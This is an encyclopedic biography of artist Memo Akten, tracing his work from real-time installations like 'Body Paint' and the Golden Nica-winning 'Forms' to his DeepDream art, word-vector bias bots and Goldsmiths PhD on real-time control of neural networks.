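# Memo Akten's career: from computational art to a Goldsmiths PhD and a university post

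## From civil engineering to award-winning studio work, up to 2014

Memo Akten, born in Istanbul in 1975, is an artist and computer scientist who makes images, sound and installations by writing software. He trained as a civil engineer, taught himself animation, co-founded a London studio and in 2013 shared a top prize in media art. The following year he left the studio for a doctorate on neural networks at Goldsmiths, University of London, and in 2020 he joined the University of California San Diego. For most of his career, Akten has wanted to play pictures the way a musician plays an instrument. He took that idea from museum installations into machine-learning research several years before image generators became consumer products.

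Akten works in computational art, in which the artist writes software that produces the images, sound or behaviour. Many of his works are real-time systems, which respond quickly enough for a person to perform with them. To respond to a moving body, such a system needs computer vision, a set of techniques for extracting information from camera images, such as where something is and how fast it moves. The works that made his name before 2014 ran on rules that people wrote by hand. He later used neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers. In a process called training, those numbers are tuned on examples until the network can do a task such as recognising or producing images.

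### An engineer who wanted to be a musician

Akten had a computer, a BBC Model B, from about the age of ten, and he told Sedbon, in *Interview with Memo Akten*, that he had programmed ever since. He also told her that he had no background in computer science, which rather understates his skills. His website lists a school prize for computer science from Robert College in Istanbul, followed by a civil engineering degree at Boğaziçi (Bosphorus) University from 1993 to 1997. His final thesis, "Automation of Reinforced Concrete Frame Structures", won second prize, and its title suggests that he was already using a computer to do engineering work.

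Akten has described the next few years in two ways. He told Bauman (2026), in *Memo Akten on Rituals as Algorithms*, that he had wanted to be a musician and drifted for a long time after university, because he thought art meant painting and sculpture and did not know that people made it with technology. Apart from student internships, he never worked as an engineer. According to an older biography from his own company, which Visual Music Archive's *Mehmet Akten* reproduces, he moved to London in 1997 and worked in the video games industry as an artist, designer and programmer until 2003. The conference organiser FITC published the same account. Both versions come from Akten himself, and neither names an employer. They are broadly consistent if the drifting concerned his direction as an artist rather than his employment. The games work is also relevant to his later work because video games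 are real-time systems.

In the same period he made short pieces of his own, including "Ecstasy" (1997, reworked in 2003), "I can't wait to grow up" (2002) and "The Morning After" (2003). Processing, a free programming environment for artists and designers, changed his idea of art. Through it he found the people making experimental web animation in Flash, among them Joshua Davis, Mario Klingemann and Robert Hodgin. He later found the community around openFrameworks, an open-source toolkit for writing audiovisual software in the fast programming language C++. Akten was already writing C++ alone when he discovered the toolkit, and FITC counted him among its core contributors.

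Akten had learned animation with commercial packages such as After Effects and 3D Studio. In these programs, an animator typically sets an object's position at chosen moments, lets the software fill in the movement between them, and then watches the result. Akten came to hate doing this with a keyboard and mouse. He also played musical instruments, where hearing each note as he played it let him adjust the next, and he wanted the same immediate feedback when making pictures.

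Akten told Sedbon, insisting that he was serious, that the wish began with the Tom and Jerry cartoons he watched over and over as a small child. Dancers followed the music in the dance shows he had seen, but in the cartoons the music followed every twitch of the body, so movement seemed to him to create sound. By the mid-2000s he was trying to build systems that would watch a dancer and translate the movement into images.

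### MSA Visuals and "Body Paint"

In 2007 Akten founded The Mega Super Awesome Visuals Company, or MSA Visuals. He has since called it a creative studio, but in his earlier biography it was a "network", which is closer to how he told Sedbon it worked. He was the only artist and programmer on small personal pieces. He worked with others on a Depeche Mode video and the street-dance show "Blaze", but wrote all the code himself. For large commercial jobs, such as interactive projections on buildings for Google Chrome and Samsung, he brought in friends and freelancers as extra programmers.

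Memo Akten's *Amoeba dance (2007)* documents a piece in which software deforms an abstract shape in time with sound from a microphone. It was the first video he posted on Vimeo. A blog about moving images featured it within days, and job offers followed. Akten regarded this as his lucky break.

He also gave away much of his code. His physics library, MSAPhysics (2008), let artists program particles, springs, attractions and collisions without advanced training. CDM, a site on music and visual technology, called its C++ version brilliant. MSAFluid, from the same year, simulates a flowing liquid. Akten based it on a method by the graphics researcher Jos Stam that keeps a simulated fluid stable at real-time speeds. Stam published the method in 1999 and presented it to game developers in 2003. The simulation divides the picture into a grid and stores a velocity for each cell. At every step, it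 adds any new pushes and carries the colour along with the flow.

Akten describes MSAFluid, a tool made for artists, as "hugely popular", and there is some outside evidence of its use. The academic paper *Generative Fluid Profiles for Interactive Media Arts Projects* cites his demonstrations and released code among artistic uses of Stam's method. Architects posting on Grasshopper, a forum for users of a modelling tool, adapted the library to make fluid flow around the footprints of buildings. They found it "not physically accurate, but visually awesome".

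The fluid library became the technical basis of "Body Paint", the installation that best shows what Akten meant by playing pictures. A visitor stands before a large projection and paints on it by moving. From the descriptions in Memo Akten's *Body Paint (2009)* and Random Magazine's *Body Paint* (2009), the process runs as follows:

1. Infrared emitters light the space and infrared cameras film it. People cannot see this light, and the cameras can pick out a body without confusing it with the bright picture on the screen.
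2. Akten's software analyses the camera feed for shape and motion, using openFrameworks and OpenCV, an open-source library for computer vision. It has no notion of a person, so a swinging coat will produce colour as readily as an arm.
3. The program translates qualities of the motion into kinds of mark. According to a description on the art site Highlike, size, speed, acceleration and curvature all affect whether strokes, splashes, drips or spirals appear.
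4. The fluid simulation spreads the colour and lets it swirl. A second library, which Akten describes in Memo Akten's *ofxMSAOpenCL (2009)*, helps by sharing out heavy calculation among the many processors of a graphics card.
5. Projectors or a video wall display the result at once. The visitor reacts to it with another movement, and when the movement stops the picture slowly fades.

The fading is deliberate, as Akten did not intend the work to be a painting program, and visitors take no picture home. He compared it to a piano that he had built and the public played, and he thought of the players as collaborators. "I don't actually care what they create, I only care what they feel," he told Sedbon. The idea of the visual instrument later became the subject of his doctorate. He applied the same principle to sound in "Webcam Piano" (2007, with a second version in 2010). Its software analyses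 gestures in front of a camera and generates conventional-sounding music from them, according to Lesterbanks' *webcam piano* (2010).

"Body Paint" can fill a wall from 4 to 50 metres wide and has no fixed number of players, which made it easy to exhibit. In 2009, the Victoria and Albert Museum in London included it in "Decode", its touring exhibition of digital design. According to Akten's own list, the City of Paris and the EYE Film Institute in Amsterdam acquired versions in 2013.

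### Marshmallow Laser Feast

Akten's next studio grew out of his collaborations with Robin McNicholas on an opera for the label Warp Records and with Barney Steel on music videos for Depeche Mode. In 2011 the three formalised the arrangement as Marshmallow Laser Feast because, as Akten recalled to Bauman, they wanted to try very big and crazy things. On his website he says that MSA Visuals evolved into the new studio. UC San Diego evidently took its identical dates and wording from his own text, but press reports from 2012 independently confirm the three partners. The trade magazine SHOOT reported that in 2012 the group was directing an advertising showcase at Cannes for the second year running.

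One of the studio's first jobs was a set of three films for Sony PlayStation in 2011, which Akten co-directed. They used projection mapping, which fits a projected image to the surfaces of a real space, here a living room. A projected scene with depth normally looks right from only one position, so the studio tracked the film camera as it moved and kept recalculating the perspective to match. On camera, the walls seemed to open onto other spaces, but a person standing elsewhere in the room would have seen a distorted picture.

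The following June the studio staged "Meet Your Creator", a performance with flying robots, at the Cannes Lions advertising festival, where it opened the New Directors' Showcase of the agency Saatchi & Saatchi. The show used 16 quadrotors (small helicopters with four rotors) and lasted about seven and a half minutes, with more than 3,000 people in the audience, according to Computer Graphics World's *KMel Robotics Uses Vicon System for Live Robotic*. Live Design's *Meet Your Creator At Saatchi & Saatchi New Directors' Showcase* credits the event concept to Jonathan Santana and Xander Smith of the agency. Marshmallow Laser Feast directed the show, KMel Robotics designed the aircraft and the musician Oneohtrix Point Never supplied the sound.

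Akten and McNicholas explained how the performance worked in Vice's *Watch This* (2012). They first considered putting lasers on the robots, but learned that France had banned them and used mirrors and LEDs instead. The team animated and simulated the flight in the 3D program Cinema 4D, exchanging drafts with the composer so that the music and movement developed together. During the performance, 20 motion-tracking cameras located the robots, and the tracking data kept them on their planned paths. Motorised spotlights on the floor followed the robots and aimed at the mirrors, which redirected the beams. An aiming error of a few degrees could make a spotlight miss, so the team had to calibrate every lamp. It also built checks for flight paths that might lead to a collision. A fireproof gauze separated the stage from the public, and the organisers refused a plan to fly the robots over the audience.

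Akten told Bauman he believed the Cannes show was the world's first live drone show, and Vice called it "the first of its kind" at the time. But the same Vice article mentions that KMel's robots had performed the James Bond theme earlier that year, so musical performance by quadrotors was not new. If those robots played before an audience, Akten's claim is wrong, though Cannes may still have been the first such show in a theatre if they played only for a camera. Akten himself said in 2012 that he had to persuade clients they would get more than the quadrotor videos they knew from YouTube. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that this was the first choreographed light show with flying robots before a live audience, and even that rests on one magazine's judgement and Akten's own belief. D&AD's *The Saatchi & Saatchi New Directors' Showcase 2012* records that the design organisation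 gave the show a Graphite Pencil.

The studio's interactive musical work "Laser Forest" followed in 2013, according to Memo Akten's *All works*. His website lists press coverage of it that year by the Huffington Post and This Is Colossal.

### "Forms" and the Golden Nica

Akten's most honoured work of these years was "Forms", which he made with Davide Quagliola, an Italian artist known as Quayola. Nexus Interactive Arts produced it, rather than Marshmallow Laser Feast. The National Media Museum in Bradford commissioned the piece for "In the Blink of an Eye", an exhibition on movement in photography and film, as part of the Cultural Olympiad, the arts programme for the London 2012 Olympics.

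"Forms" is a series of short abstract animations based on athletes in competition. Rods, blocks, spirals and balls replace the bodies and unfold across the screen in movements that a viewer can still recognise as a dive or a vault.

The museum showed "Forms" beside photographs by some of the people who had inspired it. In the nineteenth century, Eadweard Muybridge photographed people and animals in sequences of separate instants, and Étienne-Jules Marey recorded successive phases of a movement on a single plate. Akten and Quayola also named Harold Edgerton, who froze fast motion with electronic flash, and the arts centre Arnolfini lists Marcel Duchamp's painting "Nude Descending a Staircase No. 2" as another influence. The two artists told Vice (2012) that Muybridge and Marey documented the shape and history of a path, while "Forms" extrapolates from the path to things no camera could record,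 such as the forces between a body and its surroundings.

Akten and Quayola began production by choosing clips. They looked for large movements within the body combined with large movements through space, and tried to balance sideways, upward, downward and rotating motion. Katie Parnell and Eoin Coughlan then did the 3D tracking, which involves following points through a film and reconstructing their positions in space. Mark Davies supervised. Akten had by then concluded that his own software could not extract a skeleton from ordinary video, which probably explains why the tracking took a team of three.

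Akten and Quayola then built simulated environments with their own physics and let the athlete's tracked movement disturb them. This was more complex than attaching a shape to each limb and letting it leave a trail. In one clip the right hand might push a cloud of particles, and in another a foot might control a source of particles attached to springs. They varied the links between body and image to suit each clip's sport. Each clip had roughly two to four layers of animation, with one to three layers of abstraction applied to the movement itself.

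The artists used 3D Studio Max and custom software, according to Vice. The credits also list Maxime Causeret as the developer for Houdini, a program for procedural visual effects. Raffael Ziegler, who also worked on the Cannes drone show, was the 3D animator. Matthias Kispert designed the sound, whose metallic clicks and crunches give the weightless shapes some physical force. Beccy McCray was the producer, and Jo Bierton managed the production.

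"Forms" is finished animation, which visitors cannot play as they play "Body Paint", but the method somewhat resembles that of Akten's instruments. He and Quayola built a system that responded to body movement and recorded the results. The performers, however, were athletes who did not know they were performing. In the installation, a large screen showed the finished animations, and a smaller one on a plinth showed the original footage and the separate layers, which visitors could peel away.

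Akten's website gives two dates for *Forms*. The work's own page is titled *Forms (2011)*, but its credits tie the commission to an exhibition that ran from 9 March to 2 September 2012, and elsewhere on the site he lists the commission under 2012. The better date is 2012, when the public could first see the work, while 2011 is probably when work on it began. Akten hinted at this in Vice's *User Preferences*, where he predicted that 2012 would be his "Year of Houdini" because of an upcoming project with a specialist in the program. If he meant *Forms*, as Causeret's credit suggests, much of the production had yet to be done.

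The other disagreement is over who shot the footage. The artists worked from existing film. Akten gives Commonwealth Games footage as his source, and the festival's own programme entry, Ars Electronica's *Forms*, agrees with him. The credits thank the Commonwealth Games Federation and BBC Motion Gallery, the BBC's footage-licensing business, and name no camera operator. But in its press release on the prize, Ars Electronica (2013) wrote that the artists had filmed swimmers, divers, pole vaulters and gymnasts in competition, and Ars Electronica's *Quayola* repeated this a year later. Blanchard, in *Quayola and Memo Akten for the London 2012 Cultural Olympiad*, rightly called the footage archival but attributed it to the National Media Museum, probably because the museum had commissioned the piece.

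In May 2013 "Forms" won the Golden Nica, the top prize, in the computer animation, film and visual effects category of the Prix Ars Electronica, a media-art competition in Linz, Austria. The category had 775 entries that year, out of 4,071 across all seven categories. The jurors were Tomek Bagiński, Chris Bregler, Suzanne Buchan, David O'Reilly and Anezka Sebek (Ars Electronica, 2013).

The five jurors' reasons are harder to establish, because Ars Electronica's announcements contain praise from the organisers but no argument from the jury. On its page about the winners, Ars Electronica (2013) called the film captivating at first sight, and more impressive once the viewer knows that the shapes are based on real pole vaulters and gymnasts. Though this is publicity, the film does work as pure abstraction and then seems different when one learns its source. Quayola, who joined the same jury in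 2014, did not think of his work as animation and preferred to call it "time-based sculpture".

Akten left Marshmallow Laser Feast in 2014, three years after its founding, and began a PhD at Goldsmiths the same year. He writes on his website that he left to do the doctorate and to concentrate on personal work, collaborations and research. He told Bauman that he had long been interested in artificial intelligence, that Microsoft's Kinect camera had convinced him machine learning could be useful to an artist, and that he wanted to study it in depth.

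## The turn to deep learning and the Google residency, 2010 to 2016

Microsoft released the Kinect in 2010 as a games controller. Its depth camera measured the distance to each point in view, and its software used those distances to work out a moving player's skeleton in three dimensions. Akten had given up trying to extract such skeletons from ordinary video of dancers. He told Bauman that the Kinect was his turning point, ahead of the better-known advances in neural networks that followed.

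When Microsoft's researchers published their method, Akten learned that it relied on random forests. A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees, each of which is a chain of simple tests that ends in an answer. A training program selects the tests using labelled examples. The Kinect used its trees to estimate which part of the body each pixel of a depth image showed, and then estimated the positions of the joints.

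Akten's turning point came from machine learning, in which software improves at a task by processing examples, but not from neural networks. He had been curious about neural networks since the 1990s but had found only toy uses for them, such as computing XOR, a logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The Kinect could not help with "Forms" either, because the archival footage had no depth data.

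Akten was interested in deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. He called 2015 "a really big year" and gave three reasons: Google's DeepDream, Leon Gatys's method for applying the style of one picture to another, and a blog post by the researcher Andrej Karpathy about networks that generate text.

### DeepDream

According to Miller's *DeepDream*, Alexander Mordvintsev, a Google engineer in Zurich, came upon DeepDream in the early hours of 18 May 2015 while trying to understand how image-recognition networks work. Training adjusts a network's numbers until its answers about a fixed set of pictures are right. DeepDream then leaves those numbers unchanged and adjusts a picture instead.

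The user chooses an image and a layer of the network, or particular units within a layer. Let *A* be the total activity there. The program calculates how *A* would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises *A*:

new image = old image + step size × gradient of *A*

The program feeds the result back in and repeats the calculation. If part of a cloud faintly activates units that respond to birds, the first step makes it a little more birdlike. This activates those units more strongly, and after many rounds a detailed bird appears. Enlarging the picture slightly between rounds produces an endless zoom. Only the calculation of the gradient runs backwards, from the chosen layer to the pixels, though people often describe the whole process as running the network in reverse.

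In his doctoral thesis, *Deep Visual Instruments*, Akten (2021) pointed out that DeepDream is not a generative model in the statistical sense, because its network learned to classify pictures, not to produce new ones resembling its training examples. He also found it too slow to use as an instrument, since a single image took hundreds or thousands of iterations.

Akten told Bauman that DeepDream "triggered the birth" of Artists and Machine Intelligence (AMI), Google's programme linking artists with its machine-learning engineers. Mike Tyka, a Google engineer and sculptor who was an early user of DeepDream for art, gives some support for this in *Exploring the Intersection of Art and Machine Intelligence* (2016). He described "tremendous interest" from creative coders after Google released the DeepDream code, and listed Akten among the artists who began experimenting at once. In his thesis,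 Akten thanks Tyka and Kenric McDowell for making the AMI residency happen.

### Puppy-slugs and a digital god

Akten began writing about DeepDream within weeks. His website, memo.tv, dates his essay "#Deepdream is blowing my mind" to 9 July 2015. In his thesis, he recalled that the essay and its accompanying video spread widely online, and he described the topic as how machines that learn can help people reflect on how they make sense of the world. Another text on the site, *Journey through the layers of the mind* (2015), accompanies a DeepDream video of his own face and refers readers to the essay.

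In that text Akten compares the algorithm to a person who sees a rabbit in a cloud, draws the rabbit, then looks at the drawing and draws what they see in it. He takes this as a metaphor for confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever fits what one already believes. People looking at the pictures were reporting "puppy-slugs" and "bird-lizards", animals that don't exist. Akten argues that the images are "just noise with particular distributions" and that viewers complete them by projecting what they know.

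"Just noise" goes too far, because a viewer who sees something puppy-like is picking up a pattern that came from photographs. *Inceptionism*, the Google Research post that introduced the technique, explained that one of its networks had trained mostly on pictures of animals and so tended to find animals in any shape. The viewer supplies the idea of a single creature that is half puppy and half slug. Akten allows for the learned pattern when he describes the algorithm as amplifying puppy-like and slug-like features.

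He published his next major essay, "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace", on 20 September 2015, with the subtitle "A digital god for a digital culture". He gave the same title to a print. The print's page, memo.tv's *All watched over by machines of loving grace* (2015), makes two arguments under the same heading of a digital god.

Deep learning algorithms had existed for decades, and people usually credited their sudden success to faster computers and larger collections of data. Akten accepts this but adds that billions of dollars came from organisations with an interest in mass surveillance, namely internet companies that sell targeted advertising and governments fighting the War on Terror. Both wanted to automate the understanding of text, images and sounds. Google, which made DeepDream and gets most of its revenue from advertising, fits this description. The page where Akten makes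 this argument gives no figures to show how much of the progress this money explains.

The second argument is about faith. Akten says religions invented all-seeing powers to control people, and that as belief in those powers fades, societies are building a replacement that really does watch and listen, and that lives in "The Cloud, of all places". He quotes David Hume on believers who abandon their own reason as their god's demands become harder to explain. Applied to data, this would mean that people who cannot check how a system reached its answer have to take it on trust. Akten's history of religion is very crude, but the comparison does not depend on it.

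Akten worked on this theme before DeepDream existed. In 2014 he made a poem with Google's search engine. He described the poem to Artnome while discussing autocomplete, which suggests how a query might end. Its lines run from "i want to lose weight" to "i need to understand myself". In memo.tv's *Keeper of our collective consciousness* he calls the poem a collection of prayers, because people tell the search engine secrets they would keep from family and friends.

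### The Gray Area exhibition

Google and the Gray Area Foundation for the Arts, a San Francisco non-profit, opened "DeepDream: The Art of Neural Networks", an exhibition and benefit auction of 29 works, on 26 February 2016. They held a public symposium the next day. Akten showed a DeepDream print, 1.8 metres wide, that he had made from a satellite view of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

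Gray Area's reprint of a Washington Post article, *Google’s psychedelic ‘paint brush’ raises the oldest question in art*, describes how Akten made the image. He put a Google Maps screenshot through DeepDream and changed the code to get several versions. He chose one covered in eyes, one with web-like detail and one with a textured surface, and merged them in After Effects. The first version took a couple of hours and the large one a couple of weeks. He told the newspaper that people with a problem now "ask Google instead of praying", and that he found the company's store of data and expertise "quite scary".

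The print sold for $8,000. Akten's website and thesis call this the highest price of the auction, but the Post reported that one other work sold for the same amount. Wired's article, which the Gray Area foundation reprinted as *Google’s Artificial Brain Is Pumping Out Trippy—And Pricey—Art*, put the auction's total at roughly $84,000, while Akten gives $97,600 and another report on the Gray Area site gives almost $98,000. The higher figure is probably the final one.

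Emily Spratt, then a doctoral student in art history at Princeton, warned in the Post against reading the price as acceptance by the art world, since the buyers were supporting a charity they cared about. She also called Akten's explanation of the work an anarchist's rant. Peter Patchen of the Pratt Institute admired it for drawing on distrust of powerful institutions, and thought Akten should share the credit with the algorithm's creators. Christiane Paul, a curator at the Whitney Museum, gave all the credit to the artist, as she would for a picture made in Photoshop.

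In his thesis, Akten accused Google's public relations campaign of promoting the story that "Google's AI is creating art", with little mention of the artists or the foundation, and he described his research as partly a reaction to it. The coverage partly supports his complaint. Gray Area's *Google’s Computers Paint Like Van Gogh, and the Art Sells for Thousands* reproduces the Wall Street Journal's headline, and Brueck (2016), writing in Fortune, jokingly called Google's artificial intelligence "painters". It is less clear that Google planned this. Tyka's announcement named Akten and several other artists, and said that artists at Google and around the world had created the works. On the night, Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas compared neural networks to the lenses or mirrors that Hans Holbein probably used, which implies that they are tools for artists.

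### Word vectors and the question of bias

Later in 2016 Akten became one of AMI's first artists in residence. He published two reports on the residency, in August and December. The title of the first included the phrase "projecting meaning onto noise, learnt vs human bias", which extended his question about DeepDream from pictures to words.

Akten worked with word vectors, including those from Google's Word2Vec. Word2Vec represents each word as a long list of numbers, adjusted during training according to the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words used in similar ways end up with similar lists, and some relationships between words become roughly constant differences between lists. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". The model picks up these relationships from the text without being taught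 about gender or royalty, and it can pick up prejudices in the same way. A widely used version was trained on Google News.

Akten built two Twitter bots to explore these models. The first, which he documents in memo.tv's *@WordOfMath* (2016), randomly added or subtracted the vectors of random words and posted the word nearest to the result. In its output, "human" minus "god" gives "animal", and so does "science" plus "god". A reader can invent a reason for either result, and Akten wanted people to notice this difficulty. He labelled his examples "highly curated", so his choice of which results to show also adds to their apparent meaning.

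The second bot tested for stereotypes more directly. In memo.tv's *@WordOfMathBias* (2016), a random word is paired first with "man" and then with "woman", and the bot looks for the counterpart on the other side. Some of the results were:

| Starting word | Counterparts for "woman" | Counterparts for "man" |
|---|---|---|
| characters | heroines, protagonist, actresses, actors | villains, protagonist, monsters, comic |
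| organization | advocacy, group, association, charities | group, team, association, club |
| cars | vehicles, automobiles, trucks, sedan | vehicles, automobiles, trucks, vans |

Asking in both directions lets the reader compare the results, which the first bot did not. "Cars" hardly changes, whereas "organization" moves towards charity work for women and towards teams and clubs for men. These differences come from the model, but their size is uncertain. None of the lists on the page contains its own starting word, which suggests that the software excluded it, as word-vector tools commonly do. The nearest match to "cars" may have been "cars" itself, and excluding it forces the program to return a different word. Akten presented the bots as art and did not count how often such differences occurred.

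On both pages Akten writes that he is "particularly grateful" to have studied the biases in Google's word models with a Google residency, and adds a winking face to acknowledge the oddity of doing this at Google's expense. His thesis thanks AMI for the same opportunity, without the wink. He evidently saw no need to avoid the company in order to criticise it, and had already told the Post that a Google product was a fitting way to make his point about Google. The work did the company little harm, though, because other researchers had already published on stereotypes in word vectors, and the bots did not address the advertising and surveillance business that he had attacked in 2015.

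Akten held to his views afterwards, telling Artnome in 2018 that poorly regulated, closed systems from for-profit companies were "an absolute recipe for disaster". He thought algorithms could become fairer than people on average, but only if they were thoroughly regulated, with open code and data, and preferably developed by non-profits. He continued to accept Google's support, and in his thesis he thanks Google Arts & Culture for backing his collaboration with the artist Jenna Sutela.

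### Conducting text

In the other half of the residency, Akten returned to his older wish to play a machine like an instrument. In *Real-time interactive sequence generation and control with Recurrent Neural Network ensembles*, Akten and Grierson (2016) describe a system that lets a performer steer the style of a text with hand gestures while the computer writes it. Mick Grierson was Akten's doctoral supervisor, and the system later became one of the five studies in the thesis.

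A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time, here one character, and carries forward a summary of what came before. Given "the hous", the network assigns a probability to every possible next character. The program draws one according to those probabilities and feeds it back to the network as the next input. Earlier tools let a user type an opening phrase and wait for the continuation, but Akten and Grierson wanted control at every character.

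They trained a separate network on each of more than 20 bodies of text, among them Shakespeare, Jane Austen, the King James Bible, Donald Trump's speeches, love songs, the Chilcot Report on the Iraq War and the source code of Linux. All the networks used the same set of 128 characters, so the program could combine their predictions. The performer set a weight for each network with a mouse, a music controller or a Leap Motion, a device that tracks the hands. For any character *c*, the combined probability is

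P(*c*) = (*w*₁*p*₁(*c*) + *w*₂*p*₂(*c*) + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

where *w* is a network's weight and *p*(*c*) is the probability it gives to *c*. This is a weighted average. Suppose the Austen network has a weight of 0.7 and gives "e" a probability of 0.5, while the Bible network has a weight of 0.3 and gives it 0.1. The combined probability is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38. Doubling both weights changes nothing, because the division cancels it out.

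The mix of styles depends on how strongly each network predicts the next letter, as well as on its weight. After "the house", the Bible network gives a very high probability to "of", as in "the house of Judah". If it has a weight of only 0.3 but gives "o" a probability of 0.9, it contributes 0.27 to that letter. If the other networks give no letter more than 0.1, no rival to "o" can exceed 0.10. The text is therefore likely to become more biblical, which strengthens the Bible network's next prediction. This continues until the Bible network has no strong prediction and another network does. Akten and Grierson noticed that the text often changed style at words common to several sources, and the performer could encourage or resist such a change.

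In their sample output, a passage in the style of a Trump speech turns into scripture with "I will make no man an ass unto the wicked", and then into a mathematical proof. The text makes sense only over a few words at a time. With four or more networks at similar weights, the output sometimes broke down into random characters. The program also slowed down as more networks ran. A high-end laptop produced 10 to 20 characters a second with two to four networks, but about one a second with eight or more. The program skipped any network whose weight was below 5 per cent, and it ran the display separately so that the screen responded immediately to the performer's hands.

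Akten and Grierson presented the work in Barcelona on 8 December 2016, at a symposium of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where visitors could also try a demonstration. They judged that it worked as they had hoped but reported no test with other users. They had chosen text because it needed little computing power and its faults were easy to see, and they planned to move on to music, sound and drawing.

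## The Goldsmiths PhD on real-time control of neural networks, 2014 to 2021

Akten earned his PhD in the Department of Computing at Goldsmiths, with Mick Grierson as his main supervisor and Rebecca Fiebrink as his second. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, supported him through a training centre for research on games and artificial intelligence. He did most of the research between 2014 and 2019, much of it in his studio at Somerset House in London. He signed the thesis in April 2021, and its date in the Goldsmiths record is 31 May 2021. He had joined UC San Diego before his oral examination.

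### The "generate" button

According to Akten, artists who worked with neural networks in these years mostly followed one routine. They collected images, trained a generative model to produce similar ones, took random samples from the model and kept the ones they liked. They made choices before and after the model generated an image, but could not control the image as it formed. Akten compared this to pressing a "generate" button.

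Akten admired Anna Ridler, Helena Sarin and Sofia Crespo, who choose their training data so carefully that their pictures are recognisably their own, and he granted that they have a great deal of control. But changing the training data alters everything the model can produce, and retraining can take weeks, so a performer cannot use this method to adjust the picture on the screen.

Adding more controls does not necessarily help. A generative model makes each image from a list of numbers. The space of all such lists is called its latent space, and nearby points in it give similar outputs. A programmer could attach a fader to every number, but a single number usually does not correspond to anything a person could name, so one fader might alter colour, shape and subject together. Akten considers such faders no better than reseeding a random number generator.

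Akten wanted to combine real-time continuous control with meaningful human control. Real-time continuous control means that a person watches the output and keeps steering it, seeing the effect of each action almost immediately. Meaningful human control means that the person understands the controls well enough to use them. Editing software such as Adobe Premiere gives meaningful control, but people don't normally use it to perform live. Faders whose effects the user doesn't understand might respond instantly and still be useless. Drawing and playing the piano offer both kinds of control, and Akten used the name Deep Visual Instruments for real-time generative systems that would do the same with neural networks.

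The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where people disagree about how much a human must understand and decide before the use of a weapon is acceptable. Akten quotes Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who argued in 2016 that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", has no substantive control. Someone who presses a "generate" button is in the same position, though nothing lethal is at stake, because they start the process but do not shape the result.

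Akten's version of the idea has three conditions:

- **Intent.** The system must carry what the person wants into the output, even if the person began without a goal and found one while playing.
- **Predictability.** With practice, the person can anticipate what an action will do.
- **Accountability.** The result follows from the person's informed decisions, so they can answer for it, and it bears their expressive signature.

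Participants in the weapons debate look for a minimum level of human control, whereas Akten treats control as a matter of degree. Accountability in his work is also mostly about who deserves credit for a picture, rather than who is to blame for a death. A signature style is weak evidence of the kind of control he was after, because by his own account Ridler, Sarin and Crespo achieve such a style without that control.

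### Drawing by tree search

The thesis contains five studies, including the ensemble of text-writing networks from 2016. In another early study, Akten wanted a program that would sketch, say, a cat while a person pushed its pen about or added lines. If the person drew a tail, the program would fit the rest of the cat to it. Akten and Grierson (2016), in *Collaborative creativity with Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a pen that moves like the turtle in the children's programming language Logo. In one configuration it had two speeds and seven angles of turn, and so 14 possible moves at each step. The program chose among them as follows:

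1. It simulated a move and then a run of random moves after it, up to about 100 steps ahead.
2. It gave the resulting drawing to an image classifier, a network that assigns a probability to each category it knows.
3. It took the probability of the desired category as the reward for the first move and for the later moves on that branch of the tree.
4. It repeated this hundreds of times within a time limit, such as a tenth of a second, then made the move it had tried most often.

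The method is called Monte Carlo tree search. Its efficiency comes from a rule for choosing which move to simulate next, the one with the highest value of

*v*/*n* + *k* √(2 ln *N* / *n*)

where *v* is the total reward from a move so far, *n* is the number of times the program has tried it, *N* is the number of simulations from that position and *k* sets the appetite for exploration. Suppose that *k* is 1 and that, after 100 simulations, one move has an average reward of 0.6 from 50 trials and another has 0.5 from only 5. Their scores are about 1.03 and 1.86, so the program next tries the neglected move. As trials accumulate, the second term shrinks and the average reward decides.

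The program drew a recognisable 3 when paired with a very simple classifier that was right about 90 per cent of the time on handwritten digits. When paired with Inception-v3, a deep Google network that recognises a thousand kinds of object in photographs, it covered the canvas in scribble. Inception-v3 gave one scribble a 99.999 per cent probability of being a meerkat and another a 97.8 per cent probability of being a white wolf. The next most probable labels for the "meerkat" included mongoose and hyena, so the network was responding to some pattern that such animals share but that people could not see.

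The search had worked, but the classifier was unreliable for evaluating drawings. It was trained to sort photographs into categories, and nothing in that training penalised it for accepting a scribble. Other researchers had already fooled deep classifiers in a similar way. Akten concluded that classifiers became less useful for guiding drawing as they became better at recognition. His illustrated examples do not isolate that effect, because they pair the simple classifier with a digit and the deep one with animals, which are much harder to draw in a few pen strokes.

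Because the drawings failed, Akten did not develop ways for a person to intervene, and the study never reached the question of control. The program also ran at 2 to 5 frames a second, although he states elsewhere in the thesis that all his real-time systems managed at least 15. In 2017 Google's Sketch-RNN could complete a drawing that a person had begun, as Akten had hoped his program would. Google trained it on people's pen strokes and had access to a collection of more than 50 million sketches, which Akten did not have.

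### A network that trains while someone plays it

In "Hello, World!" (2017), Akten made the training of a neural network the performance. The software starts with random settings and no pictures, and trains on whatever is in front of a camera. It uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from that list. The encoder typically reduces 196,608 colour values to 128 numbers, so the networks must find regularities in the images to rebuild them.

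An ordinary autoencoder may scatter its lists anywhere, leaving gaps that decode to nonsense. A variational one has a second task, which is to keep the lists close to a standard bell-curve distribution. Training reduces the sum

reconstruction error + *W* × distribution error

Raising *W* improves the pictures made from random lists but blurs the copies of the camera image. Akten found a useful range of 0.01 to 0.1 by adjusting *W* live, and a conventional search later confirmed it.

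At each update, the software displays the camera image, the network's reconstruction of it, a variation on that reconstruction and a picture from a random list, then trains the network a little more. A network trained only on the present moment soon loses what it learned earlier, so the program also stores about 2,000 past frames and trains on a few of them at random. New frames overwrite randomly chosen old ones, so older images gradually disappear.

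A performer can play the system by moving. Akten held a red phone in front of the camera until the reconstruction was sharp, then put the phone down and raised his empty hand. The phone reappeared in the reconstructed hand and faded only as training continued.

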